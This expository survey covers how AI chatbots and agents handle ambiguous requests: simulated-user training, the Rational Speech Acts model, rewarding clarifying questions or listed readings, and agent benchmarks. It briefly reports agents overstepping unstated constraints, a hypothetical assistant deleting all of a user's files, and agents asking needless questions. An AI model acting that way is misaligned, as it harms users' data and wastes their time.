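Some of the strongest results come from simulated users. Kleine Buening and colleagues invented a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers, and had a language model write that user's follow-ups. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. However, the same language model simulated the user and judged the comparisons, and simulated users give unusually good feedback. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback for 97% of the tasks in MemoryBench, where the feedback is simulated, but for only 50% of tasks from real conversations.

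In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) used simulated customers to train AI agents that handle tasks such as changing a booking. An agent normally gets a single reward at the end for success or failure, which doesn't show which steps helped. Zhao and colleagues added a smaller reward for each step based on the customer's next reaction. The reward was +1 if the customer confirmed something or supplied requested information, 0 if the reply was vague, and −1 if the customer challenged the agent, asked for clarification or changed their mind.

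Average success across nine sets of tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Results varied widely between sets. The larger model rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one set of telecoms tasks but fell from 69.0% to 62.3% on one set of retail tasks. The simulator also privately labelled each customer's reaction, which real customers don't do. Even with these labels, a reaction can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues note that a customer's change of mind may have nothing to do with the agent. A chatbot's users may likewise decide what they want only after seeing a first attempt.

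Users can also give up without complaining. Suppose again that 40 out of 100 people who send the board request want a directors' summary, and that the chatbot writes one for all of them, so 60 people get the wrong thing. If half of those 60 complain and the rest close the window, a developer who takes silence as satisfaction will conclude that 70% of users wanted a directors' summary, the same wrong figure that the annotators gave in the earlier illustration.

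Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this error by leaving out responses that got no reply. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the curated collection had only one request and one response, so this rule excluded them entirely. The model then learns only from people who continue the conversation, who may differ from those who leave. A developer could ask a sample of silent users whether they got what they wanted, although this gives up the advantage of not having to ask.

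### Inferring meaning from the choice of words

A listener can also infer a speaker's meaning by considering what else the speaker could have said. The rational speech acts model calculates this inference. *Introduction to the Rational Speech Acts model* (Potts, 2024) works through an example with two figures, one wearing glasses and the other wearing glasses and a hat. The speaker means one of them and can say only "glasses" or "hat".

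"Glasses" is true of both figures, so a listener who considers only the literal meaning gives each a probability of 0.5. If the speaker had said "hat", this listener would have given the figure with the hat a probability of 1. In the model, the speaker chooses words in proportion to these probabilities, so a speaker who means the figure with the hat says "hat" two thirds of the time and "glasses" one third of the time. A speaker who means the other figure always says "glasses". A listener who hears "glasses" and takes this into account gives the figure without the hat a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

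| After "glasses" | Glasses only | Glasses and hat |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Speaker's probability of choosing "glasses" | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The step from "glasses" to "no hat" is an implicature, like the one in Barb's answer about the party. In general, the model has three equations, where ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1:

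P_literal(figure | word) ∝ truth(word, figure) × P(figure)

P_speaker(word | figure) ∝ exp(α × [log P_literal(figure | word) − cost(word)])

P_listener(figure | word) ∝ P_speaker(word | figure) × P(figure)

Truth is 1 if the word applies to the figure and 0 if it doesn't. P(figure) is how likely the speaker was, before saying anything, to mean that figure. Cost is how much speakers avoid a word, and α is how consistently they choose the most informative one. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) shows that the speaker's equation matches three of Grice's principles of conversation: say what is true, be informative and be economical.

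The answer depends heavily on these settings. Raising α from 1 to 4 increases the listener's probability for the figure without the hat from 0.75 to 0.94. Keeping α at 1 but giving "hat" a cost of 6 lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.501, because speakers would then say "glasses" for either figure. If the probability starts at only 0.3, hearing "glasses" raises it to 0.51.

The same calculation could apply to the board request. A user who wanted the gist could have typed "Summarise the board's report", which is just as short and has only one of the two readings. If a user who wanted a directors' summary had no equally good alternative, and the two wishes were equally common, the model would give the directors' reading a probability of 75%. But people typing quickly may never think of the alternative. If only 40% of those who send the request want a directors' summary, the model is wrong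 in the same direction as the annotators, and for a similar reason, since both rely on how a sensible person would phrase the request.

It is also unclear whether listeners reason this way. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) re-examined web experiments in which people played a single round of a game like the one with the glasses. They found that the model predicted listeners' choices no better than a simpler one based only on literal meaning and how likely people are to refer to each object.

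### Following and giving directions

A model of the speaker can be useful to a machine even if people don't reason this way themselves. Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, applied the idea to tasks with far too many possible actions and sentences to list. They trained one neural network as a listener, which turns instructions into actions, and another as a speaker, which turns actions into instructions. The listener network proposes up to 40 sequences of actions, and the system picks the one with the highest

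P_speaker(instruction | actions)^λ × P_listener(actions | instruction)^(1 − λ)

where λ sets how much the speaker network's judgement counts.

In one example, a person writes "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". The listener network on its own chooses a long route that passes two objects but wrongly ends at a sofa. Suppose it gives this route a probability of 0.6 and a shorter one 0.4. The speaker network might give the instruction a probability of 0.3 for the short route but only 0.05 for the long one, because "go to the sofa" would have described the long one more simply. With λ = 0.5, the short route scores 0.35 and the long one 0.17, so the system correctly chooses the short route.

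In this virtual maze of corridors, called SAIL, adding the speaker network raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points on single sentences and by 9 to 11 points on longer directions, where an early mistake can spoil the later steps. The gains were smaller on three rearrangement tasks, at 1.8 points for people, 0 for shapes and 2.3 for beakers of liquid. The gains didn't come just from using more networks, since ten listeners and ten speakers did better than twenty listeners on all four tasks.

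The benefit was much larger when the system gave the instructions. Here the speaker network proposed sentences, and the listener network checked whether they would lead to the right actions. The table shows how often people who followed the instructions reached the intended result.

| Task | Speaker network alone | With listener network | Instructions written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors (SAIL) | 62.8% | 75.2% | 73.2% |
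| Beakers | 29.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| People | 31.3% | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| Shapes | 60.0% | 88.0% | 66.0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 sequences of actions, with three people following the instructions for each, so small differences mean little. On the shapes task, though, the system's instructions were clearly easier to follow than those written by people. In one case, the instructions from a person and from the speaker network alone both left out where to put a shape back, while the combined system's instructions included the position.

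*Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Fried, Hu and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to photographs of real buildings. One instruction was to go through the door on the right and stop in front of the bed in the next room. The system found the bed when it used a speaker network, but without one it took the wrong door and stopped at a table that looked like a bed. In buildings outside the training data, using the speaker network to choose between possible routes raised the success rate from 30.5% to 39.3%.

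The speaker networks in these studies learned from people who had a known route or result to describe. The data therefore recorded the intended meaning before anyone wrote, as the plan did in CerealBar. Developers have no such record for the requests users send to a chatbot. They could collect similar data by giving people a purpose, such as briefing the directors, and asking them to write the request. A speaker model trained on those requests would learn how people phrase an assigned purpose, which may differ from how a manager in a hurry phrases their own.

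## Can a model be trained to ask, or to list the possible meanings, instead of guessing?

A chatbot that receives the board request could reply, "Is this for the directors, or do you want to know what the board's own report says?" It could also write both summaries and label them. Either way, the user chooses the meaning, so the chatbot doesn't have to infer it from six words. Chatbots often pick one reading and answer, perhaps partly because of how developers collect preference data.

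### Why annotators mark a question down

Suppose ten annotators compare three replies to the board request: a directors' summary, a gist of the board's report, and the question above. Six think the user wants the directors' summary and four think the user wants the gist. Each votes for the reply that seems to provide what the user wants, so the question gets no votes because it contains no summary. Yet only the question could have led to the right summary for all ten. An annotator who noticed both readings might vote for the question, but people often notice only one until somebody points out the other.

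Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why chatbots tend to presume a single interpretation. They propose that annotators answer the chatbot's question, see its next reply, and only then judge. If annotator i wants the answer y_i and ends up with ŷ_i, the score of the chatbot's first reply is

score = (number of annotators for whom ŷ_i = y_i) / (number of annotators)

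The table applies this to the board request, on the assumption that the chatbot writes the right summary if it knows the meaning and writes for the directors if it doesn't.

| First reply | Six who want the directors' summary | Four who want the gist | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' summary | Satisfied | Not satisfied | 0.6 |
| Gist | Not satisfied | Satisfied | 0.4 |
| "For the directors, or the gist of their report?" | Satisfied | Satisfied | 1.0 |
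| "How long should it be?" | Satisfied | Not satisfied | 0.6 |

The question about length ties with the directors' summary, and Zhang and colleagues settle ties in favour of the direct answer, so a question wins only if it changes the outcome for at least one annotator. If all ten annotators wanted a directors' summary, even the good question would tie, and the chatbot would learn to write the summary without asking.

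The researchers simulated the annotators in their experiments. They took questions with several accepted answers, including some from AmbigQA, and created one simulated user for each answer, so a rare reading counts as much as a common one. This makes the method less vulnerable to the annotators' bias, because annotators have to think of the gist reading but don't have to know how many users want it. But a far-fetched reading on the list can teach the model to ask about something almost nobody means.

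### What the extra turn gains

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on these preferences and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-4 simulating the users. The table gives F1, which compares the answers users received with the answers they wanted.

| Model's behaviour | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
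| Always asks, trained on the outcome of the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the outcome of the next turn | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring a clarifying question by its outcome, instead of on its own, raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which the researchers summarise as a 5% improvement. This gain was measured in models that ask about everything. Part of it is unrelated to ambiguity, since Llama 2's F1 rose from 31.0 to 38.3 on questions with only one accepted answer. The simulated users also knew the answer they were supposed to want. The researchers discarded replies that gave it away, but the remaining replies could still contain hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

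Learning when not to ask was harder. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask answered 44% of the questions directly. The researchers counted a direct answer as the right decision only if the question had one accepted answer and the model could give it. By this measure the model decided correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for answering a random 44% of questions directly and 57.7% for a separate model trained to decide when to ask. But the model's decisions matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice and 59.0% for the separate model. The model seems to have learned when asking would help it reach an accepted answer, but it barely learned to recognise ambiguity.

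### Rewarding a model for listing the readings

A model that lists the possible meanings of a request avoids the extra turn needed for a clarifying question. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to write out each interpretation of a request with its own answer. One request in their data, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", is ambiguous because the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. The model's reply should state both readings and give a database query for each.

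The only supervision is a set of accepted answers for each request. Nobody has to write down the interpretations or any clarifying questions. During reinforcement learning, the program pairs each of the model's answers with at most one accepted answer and calculates one of two rewards:

- If a request has several accepted answers, the reward is recall, the share of accepted answers that the model found.
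- If it has only one, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that were correct.

For the board request, a model gets a reward of 1/2 for writing only the directors' summary and 1 for writing both summaries. Adding a needless third version doesn't lower the reward. "Summarise the board's report" has one accepted answer, so a single correct summary gets 1, but adding a second version cuts the reward to 1/2. The model isn't given the reward that applies, so it has to infer from the request whether to list several versions.

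This makes the rewards depend on what annotators noticed. If they had missed the gist reading, the board request would count as clear, and a model that correctly listed both summaries would get only half the reward.

Saparina and Lapata trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about passages of text (Abg-CoQA) and requests for database queries (Ambrosia). Full coverage is the share of ambiguous requests for which a model found every accepted answer.

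| Method | Full coverage, passages | Full coverage, databases | Precision on clear requests, passages | Precision on clear requests, databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the same model | 45.5% | 3.8% | 40.6% | 18.8% |
| Prompting a 235-billion-parameter model | 45.5% | 18.3% | 42.1% | 57.8% |
| Training it to imitate accepted answers | 20.3% | 58.8% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 74.1% | 40.7% | 74.7% |

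The skill carried over to an unfamiliar set of database requests, where the model trained with reinforcement learning had full coverage of 49.1%, compared with 9.1% for the one trained by imitation. But on passages, the reinforcement learning model listed far too many answers, and about 59% of its answers to clear questions didn't match the accepted answer. The researchers point out that a program can check a database query by running it, whereas they had to reward answers about passages by their word overlap with the accepted ones. They also repeated ambiguous examples in training until they outnumbered clear ones three to one, which may have encouraged the model to give lists.

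Three annotators then judged 172 pairs of interpretations and answers, taken from 30 ambiguous requests in each dataset. They considered the interpretation compatible with its answer in 90.0% of judgements for passages and 91.7% for databases. Their instructions were to accept a wrong answer if the interpretation explained it, because a user who sees the interpretation can quickly reject the answer. The evaluation therefore supports the interpretations as labels for the answers, but it didn't test whether people prefer a list to a single answer.

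### When is a question worth asking?

An assistant should ask when guessing would cost the user more than answering the question. Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, L the cost of acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of the question. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose again that 60% of the people who send the board request want the gist, that a wrong summary wastes ten minutes, and that a question takes one minute to answer. Writing the gist without asking wastes 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If the user's open files made the gist 95% likely, guessing would waste only half a minute on average, less than the question would take. Guessing saves time only when the gist is more than 90% likely. That threshold rises above 99% if the assistant is about to email the summary to the directors and a mistake would take two hours to fix.

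This assumes that the user's reply resolves the ambiguity. If it does so only a fraction r of the time, the left-hand side becomes r × (1 − p) × L. With r = 0.8, the question about the board request takes one minute and saves an average of 3.2, so it is still worth asking.

Estimating p is the hard part. A model trained on the annotators in the earlier illustration would estimate that 70% of users want the directors' summary. By that estimate, guessing would lose the user 3 minutes on average, but writing for the directors would really lose them 6. If a question takes one minute, the error does no harm, because the model asks anyway. But if the user is in a meeting and a question takes three and a half minutes, the model will guess, and guess wrongly for most users.

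Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, likewise argue that the right number of questions depends on the stakes and urgency, and that a question can be unnecessary when one reading is dominant. For example, "She's from Boston" rarely refers to Boston, Georgia. Their method simulates several conversations to estimate how widely the user's possible intentions vary. When it could ask about only 10% of the inputs, the improvement was twice as large as with randomly chosen inputs.

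An assistant also has to choose which question to ask. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) scores a question by how much it is expected to narrow down the possible solutions, minus a penalty for having to get an answer. Suppose a summary could be for either of two audiences and have any of four lengths, which makes eight possibilities. "Is it for the directors?" leaves four possibilities whatever the user says, a gain of one bit. "Do you want one page for the directors?" leaves one possibility if the answer is yes but seven if it is no, an average gain of only 0.54 bits. The calculation treats all eight as equally likely because the model's own probability estimates may be biased. It also ignores how much each choice matters to the user, so a question about bullet points could score as highly as one about who the readers are.

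### How models behave when a task is unclear

Several methods estimate p by having a model answer the same request many times and checking whether the answers differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that this check often fails to detect faulty requests. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran the programs to compare their behavior. All ten behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version.

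Some of these programs were right because the model settled on the intended reading, but on 23% to 55% of the underspecified tasks it settled on a wrong one. One unaltered MBPP task, for example, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that returned the largest number, but the task's tests required the largest whole number.

Ten identical programs don't prove that a model would never write anything else. The chatbot in the earlier example, which wrote the directors' summary 98% of the time after training, would produce ten in a row about four times in five. Richter and Papadakis calculate that 300 programs per task are needed to be 95% confident that any other behaviour has a probability below 1%. For the 378 MBPP tasks, that would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

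They also simulated an assistant that asks a question only when its programs disagree. On the ambiguous tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, well short of the 75.8% it reached with the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks it delivered a wrong program without asking.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, can ask a person questions as they work. *LHAW* removed information from such tasks to make 285 underspecified versions, and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew what was missing. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 78% in at least one of three attempts with the tool, compared with 47% without it. GPT-5.2 completed 74% with the tool and 42% without it. Both models had completed all of the fully specified versions.

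The models differed greatly in how readily they asked. On the same set, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and Gemini 3 Flash never did. A language model that reviewed the attempts containing questions judged that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessarily in 38% of them, while the Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. In trials with Gemini 3 Flash, replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more damage than deleting it, because agents often confidently assumed what the phrase meant, whereas a missing detail could prompt them to ask.

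*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context). It used 48 tasks in seven versions, with 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions. The last column shows estimated results if someone had, assuming that agents that asked would have done as well as on the complete version.

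| What was unclear | Finished the task | Finished within the constraints | Estimate with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that hasn't been given a goal gets stuck and so has a reason to ask, but one that hasn't been told to stay out of certain files can finish the job without noticing a problem. The score of zero is harsh, since the agents broke rules that nobody had told them, but few of them asked what they were allowed to do. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Agents in NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A developer can therefore change how often an agent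 asks by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats misunderstanding as a safety risk. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". An earlier version, from February 2025, had the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this rule as a guideline, OpenAI's weakest kind of instruction, which context alone can override. The assistant could therefore answer a user who is evidently in a hurry instead of asking a question.

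OpenAI revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) covers false premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but doesn't mention clarifying questions. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec in 87% of its tests. That figure covers the whole document, so it doesn't show how often the model asks for clarification when it should.

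Anthropic's overview of the constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. That principle favours letting users settle what they meant, but it could support asking a question, listing the possible meanings or writing a quick draft that the user can correct.

"As appropriate" leaves the trade-off between p, L and c to the model's judgement. A fixed rule would do worse, since the same words can warrant a question before the model sends an email and a guess when the user only wants a draft. But the phrase gives annotators little guidance, and those who find questions irritating will apply it differently from those who don't.

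### Will users put up with it?

Most of these experiments used simulated users, who don't get annoyed by questions. *LHAW* notes that questions interrupt real users, delay the work and, in excess, erode trust. Models can ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. When Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions described the user as waiting beside it to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and the answers raised its progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points. When the instructions described a busy executive, it asked fewer than half as many questions (124) and gained 16.7 points, about two thirds as much.

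Lists take time to read. Kobalczyk and colleagues object that a user choosing from every possible solution must examine them all, and they recommend questions with a few possible answers. Saparina and Lapata partly accept this objection, limiting their lists to five readings and suggesting a question when there are more. Within that limit, lists work best for short answers. A user can compare two database queries in seconds, but would take longer to read two ten-page summaries than to answer one question.

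A more serious objection is that some users have no settled meaning to report. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, studied 32 people as they defined what makes an essay good. Their system, AttriFy, asks questions until a description such as "clarity" is specific enough to turn into a program that scores essays. For comparison, participants also used a chatbot that proposed programs at every step. One participant said that a question from AttriFy had "provoked my thought process", while another complained that it got stuck on an issue that "wasn't something I was interested in at all".

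Further answers didn't reliably narrow the meaning. AttriFy estimates how many interpretations a description allows, and this estimate rose after 46% of answers and fell after 48%. One participant kept adding detail about what counts as good reasoning, such as credible sources and how an essay combines them, and each addition left more to interpret. Twelve participants preferred AttriFy, 16 preferred the other chatbot and four had no preference. These preferences are weak evidence of which chatbot was better, because 20 of the 28 participants who chose one picked whichever they had used second.

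Judging an essay is an unusually open-ended task. A manager who sends the board request probably knows who the summary is for, but may not know how long it should be until they see one. An assistant could therefore ask about the reader, then choose a length for the draft and state that assumption so the manager can correct it.
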